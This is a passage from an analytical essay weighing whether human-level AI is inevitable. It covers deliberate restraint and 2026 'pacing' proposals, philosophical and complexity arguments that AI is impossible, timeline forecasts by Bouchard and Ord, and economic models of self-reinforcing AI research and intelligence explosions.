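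A constant 5% also assumes there is a method to find. Someone who is only 80% sure of that should put the chance of human-level AI arriving at 4% in the first year (80% of 5%) and 80% eventually. If 50 years pass without success, they should become much less confident that a method exists, and their estimate for the next year should fall to about 1.2%.

Feedback raises h only while research continues, because better AI cannot help to produce its successor once the work has stopped. If AI research runs the same 2% risk each year of stopping for good as the railway company did, and has a 5% chance of success in each year it survives, the probability that it eventually succeeds is about 71%. If feedback raises the yearly chance of success to 20%, that probability rises to about 91%. The remaining 9% is the chance that the work stops first.

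### Deciding not to build it

Progress could also stop because people choose to stop it. In 2019 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Lovely answers that technology happens because people make it happen. Companies may want AGI to replace workers, but governments also care about employment and social stability, and he sees no reason to assume that they will want it too.

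He also thinks governments could enforce a refusal. The most advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Governments could require the companies that rent out computing power to halt any training run that broke the rules. A threshold of $100 million per run would exempt small developers, and nobody would need to inspect every line of code.

Fernando Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, asking, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" By his count there are in effect two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly and hire the same few people from each other. He notes that even North Korea built a nuclear weapon, but only the United States and China are in the race for advanced AI.

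A government would have to intervene in only a few places, but more than the two Borretti counts. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the two leaders stopped, others would probably catch up within about a year.

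Cost is also a weaker barrier than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would fall below Lovely's $100 million threshold in a little over two years and cost about $4 million in five. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrain research on efficiency as well.

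Borretti argues that superintelligence is not too valuable to refuse, because people would not be the ones to enjoy the wealth, and rich societies already give up a great deal of wealth by regulating things like nuclear power and housing. He also rejects the argument that China will build it if America does not, because the Chinese can understand the danger as well as anyone else. Both replies depend on his belief that superintelligence would destroy humanity. A government that thought the risk was 2%, or that it applied only to other countries' careless engineers, would have much less reason to hold back.

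AI Now objects instead that talk of AGI gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability". According to this story, if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, so investors should keep paying and governments may as well "sit on their hands". AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars amid similar promises and fears of a foreign rival, then Japan. The initiative failed even by its own standards. AI companies' financial interest is a good reason not to take their word that AGI is coming, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, because they would have the same interest if AGI were close.

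### Technologies that people have held back

Lovely's best evidence that people can refuse a technology is that they have done it before. Nobody has cloned a human being, although he says it has been technically possible for more than a decade. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety rules. Governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen national nuclear weapons programmes, partly because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries have also agreed to ban biological weapons and blinding lasers.

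The DNA experiments were paused, then went ahead once there were rules for them. The nuclear treaties limited how many countries had the bomb, but only after several had built it. If even one laboratory builds human-level AI, the prediction that nobody ever will is false, however few others follow. So the nuclear record is better evidence that people could limit the spread of human-level AI than that they could prevent its invention.

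Cloning is a closer parallel, because people have prevented even the first case. But a cloned child would give a country no military advantage and a company very little profit, whereas every step towards human-level AI has already been useful to somebody. Lovely also mentions the imprisonment of the only scientist to have genetically engineered human beings. His imprisonment shows how seriously governments took the prohibition, but it came after the children were born. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

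Lovely also questions whether the atomic bomb was inevitable. The United States built it in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks that if the Americans had not built one during the war, it is unclear when "or possibly even if" anyone would have. This is one historian's judgement about what might have happened, and other countries had begun their own research. It is still a useful warning against assuming that a technology was inevitable because someone built it.

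The usual reply, in line with Bostrom's conjecture, is that restraint only delays human-level AI. Some advocates of restraint agree. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, and its researchers think that people can slow it but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lovely himself concedes that if humanity survives for many millennia, nobody can know that it will never build AGI.

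But a delay can be very long. If a ban cut the yearly chance of arrival from 5% to 0.1% and held it there, reaching an even chance would take nearly 700 years instead of about 14. A delay also leaves more time for something else to end the research. With the 2% yearly risk of a permanent stop, a yearly chance of 0.1% means that human-level AI has less than a 5% chance of ever arriving. So restraint that only delays human-level AI can, if it lasts, make it unlikely ever to arrive.

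Borretti thinks calling something "inevitable" hides how much the date matters. He suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, meaning certain within n years, so that people have to give a number. Otherwise they go from "this will happen within a million years" to "we may as well do it now", which he compares to arguing that since he will die someday, he might as well die today.

### Pacing in 2026

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed in a particular jurisdiction. In June Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, modelled loosely on missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't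 convinced*, doubted that the company really wanted to slow down.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July, and the number later reached 1,386. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Vinge made a similar argument in 1993 and concluded that nobody could stop, whereas the signatories hoped that everyone could slow down together.

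By September some companies had temporarily changed their pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The White House was less interested in such pacing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms President Trump offered AI companies that month as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

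On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and described Anthropic's own measures. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. For legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

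The next day Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
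| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027, for every model improvement | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; about 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

These results come from a forecasting model and have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low. The pretraining delay probably gains so little because research continues in the meantime, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than it would have in November. The waiting periods gain more because they interrupt the feedback by keeping each new model out of the work on its successor for a while.

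One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pretraining delay slowed Anthropic down, asking if the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a trick. If the delay is genuine, it is weak evidence against the view that competition makes any voluntary slowdown impossible, since Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race.

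It is much weaker evidence that anyone will stop. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He does believe that people can choose how and how fast to build it. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, because he thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

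### Does believing in inevitability make it true?

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be "in large part" because enough powerful competitors believe it is and are racing to be first. The history of the atomic bomb shows that a false belief about a rival can drive such a race. Borretti describes the same reasoning among AI executives, who think superintelligence is coming anyway, so their own company had better build it first and build it well. He thinks the belief also leads people who worry about AI to look for ways to make superintelligence safe and never consider preventing it.

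Companies could still race to build AGI without believing it is inevitable. Suppose that coming second would cost a company $100 billion, and that it could avoid this loss by spending $20 billion on a race. Racing would be worthwhile if the company thought there was more than a 20% chance that a rival would otherwise get there first. Persuading its managers that AGI has only a 50% chance of arriving would not change their decision. AI companies can also make money from systems well short of AGI, which gives them a reason to keep improving those systems whether or not they believe AGI is inevitable.

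Belief in inevitability can also have the opposite effect. A company that only wanted AGI to exist, and believed it was inevitable, could save its money and let somebody else build it. The people who proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 believed that it could not be prevented. Fisher and Severini don't measure how much investment depends on the belief, so "in large part" is a guess.

The belief that rivals will not slow down probably matters most to a race, and people can change that belief without settling whether AGI is inevitable. When Anthropic proposed its global mechanism in June, it said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and that each would need a credible way to show it had slowed down. Nobody has yet built such a verification system. Until someone does, even a company that doubts AGI is inevitable has reason to fear that its competitors are working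 on it.

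## The arguments for "never" and for "not soon, if ever"

Human-level AI might never arrive, even if no company or government ever held back, because it might be impossible. Someone who says "never" for this reason needs to argue that some barrier rules out every method, including those nobody has invented. People who say "not soon, if ever" usually make a smaller claim, that present systems lack certain abilities and nobody knows how to provide them. Each new AI ability counts directly against the smaller claim, but it counts against the argument for "never" only if the supposed barrier should have prevented it.

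### A brain that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. The argument that Landgrebe and Smith (2022) give in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* has five premises:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
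2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

If all five are true, human-level AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith keep the same core argument in the second edition of the book (2025).

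The behaviour of a complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, depends on more of its past than the last step or two, and averaging that behaviour over space and time loses information. Turbulence in a fluid is one of the simplest examples. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so their argument doesn't depend on a soul or anything else non-physical. They deny that anyone can use those laws to work out what a brain will do.

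Landgrebe and Smith also mean "impossible" in a very strong sense, mainly that of problems mathematics shows to have no solution. Their example is the halting problem. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown much less than this. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) says the fourth premise could mean either that mathematicians currently know of no way to model complex systems well enough, or that no such way can exist. The argument requires the second reading, but the evidence supports only the first. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem by assuming that one exists and deriving a contradiction, whereas Landgrebe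 and Smith derive no contradiction from the existence of a good model of the brain.

They offer a judgement about the future of mathematics. They think such a model would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought no such advance possible. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. The pessimism of great physicists is a reason not to expect a breakthrough soon, but it doesn't prove that one will never come.

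The second and third premises are weaker still. Two programs can put the same list into alphabetical order by different steps, and an AI could likewise do people's intellectual work without copying how the brain does it. Engineers also build many things whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that can't be analysed mathematically include steam engines and computers. Language models are another example, since their developers had no equations for predicting what a model would write and obtained its abilities by training it.

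Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model of the brain would fail, because its results would diverge exponentially from reality. An error that doubled every second would grow about a thousandfold in ten seconds. Errors growing that fast would make it impossible to predict what a particular person will think next, but human-level AI does not have to match a particular person's thoughts. Two people who begin the morning with nearly identical thoughts may have very different ones by lunch, and both are still intelligent. Rapaport notes that human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only needs to fall within it.

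Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they ask only for an "adequate" model, one good enough to engineer with, rather than a perfect one. But then they need to show that every imperfect model is inadequate, and language models have undermined one of their main examples. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. They expected conversation programs to fail to understand puns, for example. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject and can explain puns.

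If the argument were sound, it would rule out human-level AI on any computer, whatever the software. It would be weaker against a device grown from living nerve cells, because growing one doesn't require a mathematical model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives to software emulation for separate reasons.

### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of logic to argue that no computer can equal the human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work.

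The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F could prove G, F would be inconsistent. So F cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

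Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some computer program can prove everything a human mathematician can. The results it can prove are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

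The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the third premise assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. But this F would have to capture everything she could ever prove. Nobody has written down such a system, and if somebody did, she might not know whether it was consistent. Good mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction.

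The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a related point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, which hardly shows that he is less intelligent than they are. Gödel himself was more cautious than Lucas. He thought that either the human mind surpasses every machine of this kind or there are mathematical problems people can never solve.

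A sound version of the argument would apply to every digital computer, but not to every machine. Penrose thinks that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can calculate, and people might one day build a device that uses them too. The argument also has little bearing on human-level AI. Almost no job involves recognising the Gödel sentence of the system that describes one's own reasoning, so a program that could do everything else could still do roughly all of people's intellectual work.

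For the same reason, AI's success in mathematics does not refute Lucas and Penrose. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest part of FrontierMath shows that computers can solve very difficult problems, which Gödel's theorem does not rule out.

### Learning that would take too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) argued that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is possible in principle but would take longer than the age of the universe.

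They imagined an engineer with free access to examples of how people behave in different situations and any learning method she can devise. She has to find a program, no larger than a fixed size, that responds to new situations as a person might. It doesn't have to do this perfectly, only noticeably more often than random guessing would. Their argument then runs:

1. Anyone who creates human-like AI by training it on data must be able to solve at least this learning problem.
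2. A method that solved it in a practical amount of time would also provide a fast way to solve every problem in a large class called NP.
3. No such fast way exists.

NP consists of problems whose solutions are quick to check, though they may be very slow to find. One example is fitting a school's exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two at once. For the hardest problems in NP, the time every known method needs can grow exponentially with the problem's size. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need more steps for n = 300 than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has proved the third premise, but most computer scientists believe it. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that the learning problem is intractable and that AI systems built in the near future can be at best "decoys".

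In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objected that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. A problem is hard in this technical sense if no fast method works on all its cases. The proof therefore shows, at most, that no fast method can learn every possible pattern of situations and responses. The engineer has to learn only the patterns found in human behaviour, which may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also hard in this sense, but programs have found it for real maps with thousands of cities.

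Guerzhoy describes two obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. The second is allowing for each learning system's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into it. Hall's opponents treated such assumptions as a limit, but here they could help. A system whose assumptions happened to suit human behaviour might learn it quickly even if it could never learn most other patterns.

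Language models are good evidence for Guerzhoy's position. The engineer's program only has to beat random guessing by a noticeable margin, and models trained on text do far better than that across a very wide range of human writing, so writing does not appear to be one of the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that writing is only part of human behaviour, but they would need a reason to think that the rest is harder in the way their argument requires.

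Even a repaired proof would rule out only one method, training on data about behaviour. It would not rule out the brain emulation that Chalmers described, which does not have to infer a mind from its behaviour. Nor would it rule out a system that did people's work in a different way than people do.

### Slow learners

None of the three arguments justifies "never", but "not soon, if ever" requires only that present systems lack something important and that nobody knows how to supply it.

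Yarrow Bouchard thinks current AI systems lack the ability to learn quickly. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. The main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compared it with an imagined professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years of play. Even on this extremely generous assumption, the person learned more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar.

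Slow learning matters less for a system that people can copy. Once about 2,600 copies of AlphaStar are playing, its total practice divided by the number of copies is less than each of Bouchard's imaginary professionals needed.

The stronger part of the argument, however, is that copying does not help when circumstances change. Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents had played it often enough to learn its weaknesses. AlphaStar could not adapt between games. Bouchard argues that nearly every job involves this kind of change, and that research involves more than most. A system that needs thousands of examples of each new situation will keep falling behind.

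AI companies have mostly tried to make up for slow learning with more data and computing power. Bouchard replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Very few recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, for example, and important business negotiations happen in private. As for computing power, Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Ord calculated that scaling it up again by as much as companies already had would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

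Bouchard calls this "physically impossible", but it is only practically impossible, because the calculation depends on training methods staying as they are. The figures imply a millionfold increase in computation. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, they would provide the equivalent of that increase in about 13 years with no extra electricity. That is a long time, so the calculation supports "not soon" unless some other route needs less computation.

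Bouchard made one easily tested claim, that no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, even though the models had absorbed most of the world's written knowledge. Bouchard doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would change this.

Less than eight months later, an OpenAI model had done it. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured roughly how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians thought a square grid was about the best arrangement. The model found a better one. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Ord thought the result was in one way shallow, because a person who happened to know the right two branches of mathematics might have found it. But several mathematicians had worked on the problem, and nobody had previously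 connected those branches. AI systems have since proved much harder results.

They did this without becoming fast learners. In the same interview Ord called inefficient learning "an Achilles heel" of current methods and said that it hadn't improved much. A toddler can learn what a pig is from one or two pictures and then recognise a real one, and nobody knows how to make a machine learn so much from so little. Bouchard was therefore right about this weakness but wrong that it would stop AI from making discoveries. It is still a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do jobs that change constantly and leave few records.

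Bouchard considers AGI by 2032 almost out of the question, but does not think that human-level AI is impossible. If science continues for another thousand years, Bouchard expects that people will "surely at some point" learn how to build it, which is very close to conditional inevitability.

### Ord's wide range

Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is far less certain about dates. He forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines as AI capable of taking over the world and of doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He sees roughly a 20% chance in the next five years, which is over 200 times Bouchard's figure for a slightly longer period. Transformative AI is a higher standard than human-level AI, so his numbers are compatible with human-level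 AI arriving somewhat earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he nevertheless thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

One of Ord's reasons is that nobody knows how much is left to do. AI systems first learned to recognise handwritten digits, then objects in colour photographs, and each time researchers moved on to a harder test. Ord used to feel that human-level AI was about one more test away, but now he wonders whether there could be ten more.

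The same uncertainty affects the trend that many forecasters rely on. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length of task that AI can complete half the time. This length has grown exponentially. Ord points out that even if this growth continues for ever, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI.

This is a serious objection to any precise date, but it is weaker support for a long wait, because not knowing how long the tasks must be adds decades only if progress also slows down. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. If AGI required tasks of 40,000 hours, about twenty years of full-time work, rather than 40 hours, it would take ten more doublings, or five more years.

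Ord expects it may. Some of the growth in computing power came from companies spending much more and from chip manufacturers switching existing factories to AI chips. Manufacturers can switch a factory only once, and building new ones takes years. Training data is also running short, since AI companies have already used most of the books and scientific papers ever written, and each year adds little to the total.

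He also thinks the recent gains are misleading because they are concentrated in subjects where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, and training can reinforce whatever worked. To learn to run a café the same way, it might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Astra's results partly fit this explanation, since it did much better on mathematics than on operating an ordinary computer. But software can also check many computer tasks, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

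Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suggested some ways round the problem. Training on well-defined tasks might also improve a model's performance on messy ones. Companies could hire many people to grade work that a computer can't check, which by some estimates would only double the cost of a training run. Ord agreed that these things might happen, which is why he doesn't rule out an early date.

Mathematics provides a partial test of his view. In July Ord described three layers of mathematical work: proving theorems, choosing which questions to ask and inventing new fields. He thought AI was just beginning to manage the first, and said it might reach the others within a year or so. AI's ability to prove theorems then improved enormously in a few months. This shows that AI can master a layer very quickly once it starts, but not how many layers other kinds of work have.

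Some abilities may also take time to acquire, however intelligent the system is. Ord compares a superintelligent AI fresh from training to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. He guesses that gaining the missing experience could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learned, but they would still have to wait to experience a once-in-a-decade financial crisis. This delay would postpone AGI under a definition as strict as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which compares AI with excellent professionals.

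### "Could" and "will"

Another mistake on Ord's list is presenting a forecast of when people could build advanced AI as a forecast of when they will. Many forecasters estimate when companies could build it if business went on as usual. If governments then banned the technology and it did not exist by 2040, these forecasters could still say they had been right, because companies could have built it. Ord objects that nobody could show such a forecast to be wrong, and that people planning their work usually need to know when the systems will exist.

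He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that deliberate choices will prevent advanced AI from arriving by 2040. If there were an 80% chance that companies could build it by then, and a 10% chance that governments would stop them if they could, the chance of it being built would be 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Wiblin replies that when AI becomes feasible still matters, because people have to decide before then whether to go ahead.

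Someone can also say "if ever" without believing in any technical barrier, because people might refuse to build human-level AI even without a ban. Intellectuals a century ago expected people to breed superior human beings as soon as they could, and Ord thinks this hasn't happened mainly because researchers came to think it was wrong.

Many forecasts of an early date assume that AI will soon take over AI research and supply whatever present methods lack. Ord doubts this too. He thinks even instantaneous programming might not bring the date forward by much, because researchers also have to decide what to try when nobody knows what will work. In July he saw little evidence that AI could do that. He thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI.

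## When a self-reinforcing process runs away and when it slows

Better AI can speed up AI research without setting off an explosion. What matters is whether each improvement speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows it down. Economists and AI researchers usually compare the two with a short equation. Let A be some measure of how good AI is, and suppose that its speed of improvement depends only on its present level:

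dA/dt = kAʳ

The left side is how much A rises per year. The constant k scales this rate, and the exponent r determines how strongly the rate depends on A.

### Growth below, at and above the threshold

If r is below 0, every gain makes the next one slower. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount each year and there is no feedback. Any r above 0 makes the process self-reinforcing, because a higher A brings faster improvement. But if r is between 0 and 1, the speed of improvement rises by a smaller percentage than A does, so A's percentage growth keeps falling. If r is 1, A's percentage growth stays constant, so A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, A's percentage growth keeps rising, and A becomes infinite in a finite time.

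The results are very different even when A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year in every case:

| r | A after 10 years | Years for A to reach 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 3.3 | 1,023 |
| 0 (no feedback) | 6 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 148 | 6.9 |
| 1.3 | Infinite after about 6.7 years | 4.3 |

When r is 0.8, A rises 32-fold in ten years. Its speed of improvement rises 16-fold, from 0.5 to 8 units a year, but its growth rate falls from 50% to 25% a year. So the process reinforces itself throughout but never runs away.

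When r is 1.3, the first doubling takes about 1.25 years and each later one takes about 81% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 6.7 years in total. In general, this total is 1/((r − 1)k) years when A starts at 1.

Mathematicians call the point where a quantity becomes infinite a singularity, a narrower meaning than Vinge's. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. An equation with a singularity may fit well for a while and then fail before the date when it reaches infinity. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of world population. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations now expects the total to level off at around 11 billion.

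The last column of the table matters most for when human-level AI arrives. Suppose human level is 32 on this scale. Feedback with r = 0.8 shortens the wait from 62 years to 10, and raising r to 1.3, which makes the process run away, saves fewer than six more years. So a loop too weak to cause an explosion can still bring human-level AI much sooner.

### Jones's model of research

The usual way to estimate r starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

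dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, since two teams may make the same discovery. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.8, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate of A by about 43% if the number of researchers stays the same.

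If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above 0, the exponent on A is below 1, so progress cannot stay exponential. Jones attributed the exponential progress of the past to continued growth in the number of people.

Automated researchers could multiply much faster than people. Ord describes how economists fit them into the model. Let A be the efficiency of AI, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If AI does all the research and has a fixed amount of computing power C, then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

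dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation at the head of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β. The process runs away if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder ideas slow it down. For example, if λ is 0.6, then r is 1.3 when β is 0.3, but 0.8 when β is 0.8.

Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because A measures efficiency and not intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

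Many papers focus instead on whether λ/β, which they call the returns to research, exceeds 1. Confusingly, some of them, such as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), also call this ratio r. The ratio is the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. In Jones's model, steady growth requires λ times the growth rate of L to equal β times the growth rate of A, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. If the ratio is above 1, doubling the number of automated researchers more than doubles their efficiency. This more than doubles their number again, and the next doubling comes sooner.

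The two tests always agree, because when β is positive, both λ/β > 1 and 1 + λ − β > 1 simply mean λ > β. But the numbers are usually different:

| λ | β | 1 + λ − β | λ/β | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | Runs away |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Growth rate falls |

A paper that reports 2 and one that reports 1.3 may therefore be describing the same process. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the popular names "foom" for the case above the threshold and "fizzle" for the case below it.

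Chan and colleagues put estimates from past AI research into this model and find that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it down. They add that the returns must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits.

### Weak links and extra loops

Jones's model treats λ and β as constants, and its AI version assumes that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a more general test that also works while people still do some of the research. They break the loop into links and ask, for each link, how much a 1% increase at one end increases the other.

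Suppose that 1% more efficient methods make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up the search for better methods by 0.6%. These effects multiply, so the loop through AI has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and weakening either link would weaken the whole loop. If 1% more efficient methods also speed up the search by 0.2% by helping researchers directly, the total strength is 0.5. This total serves as r, so there is feedback, but each round adds proportionally less.

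Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts, in which the total exceeds 1 for a while and then drops. Suppose training an AI involves two equally expensive processes, and AI is good at making only one of them cheaper. Progress may accelerate at first, but even making that process free would only halve the total cost. The same happens when AI improves a part that is already close to its limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

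Other loops could make up for a weak one. AI companies can spend their growing income on more chips, in which case C is no longer fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The singularity still occurred when AI could not yet do some tasks, provided automation spread fast enough.

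Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build and run chip factories. Forethought put the chance that each loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip factories, but called these numbers very rough. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Training a new model takes about three months, putting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

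The economist Phil Trammell objects to the assumption that λ is constant, because it implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers contribute at once.

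What happens to automated AI research then depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, Jones's model still gives the right answer.
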